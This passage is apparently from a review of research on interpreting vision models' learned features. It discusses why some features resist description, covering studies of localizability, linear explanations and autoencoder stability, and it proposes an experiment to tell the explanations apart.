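Colin and colleagues found that models whose features fire in small areas were easier to interpret. Across the six models, the rank correlation between this locality and localizability was 0.91. They also concluded that interpretability is unrelated to performance because none of the correlations between the two was statistically significant, but six models are too few to support that conclusion. The correlations with classification and segmentation performance were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so there may well be a trade-off between interpretability and performance on these tasks.

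### Features nobody can name

When people fail to describe a feature, the neuron may be combining many weak cues in a way that no short phrase captures. If so, longer descriptions should keep improving the predictions a little at a time. Oikarinen and colleagues found a hint of this in their automated tests. For the transformer, allowing Linear Explanations to combine concepts raised its correlation from 0.30 to 0.35, with an average of 1.8 concepts per neuron, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

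People may also recognise a property but lack a word for it, in which case they should be able to point to the feature in new photographs but struggle to describe it. Colin and colleagues found individual features that people could locate but not describe accurately, although the models that did well on one task usually did well on the other.

Alternatively, researchers may have examined the wrong unit. No single phrase fits neuron 4e:55, but "cat faces" and "car fronts" are both easy to understand. The description "cat faces or car fronts" would predict the neuron's responses quite well, so the neuron is articulable in a weak sense. But that description would hide the fact that the network is storing separate features, which another direction might represent more simply.

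An experiment could help distinguish these explanations by showing one group of people a feature's example images and giving another group only a written description. Both groups would then predict how strongly the feature responds to new photographs, chosen to cover its whole range of responses.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Examples help, but descriptions don't | People lack the words |
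| Neither helps, but both help for another unit in the same layer | Researchers examined the wrong unit |
| Neither helps for any unit they try | There may be no simple description |

The last result cannot be conclusive, because someone might still find a better unit or a better phrase. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have learned "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but make little sense to people. They checked whether unreliable autoencoders could explain the low scores instead. When they retrained each autoencoder from a different random start, between 50% and 84% of the features reappeared, depending on the model. When they restricted the analysis to these stable features, localizability changed by at most 3.3 points, and both models trained on labels still scored higher than all four foundation models.

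This makes it less likely that random differences between autoencoders caused the gap, but a stable direction can still be the wrong unit. Fel and colleagues found that small blocks of directions encoded DINOv3's activity more compactly than single directions did. If some of the model's features vary continuously, people who saw one direction at a time may have been trying to name only part of a feature.
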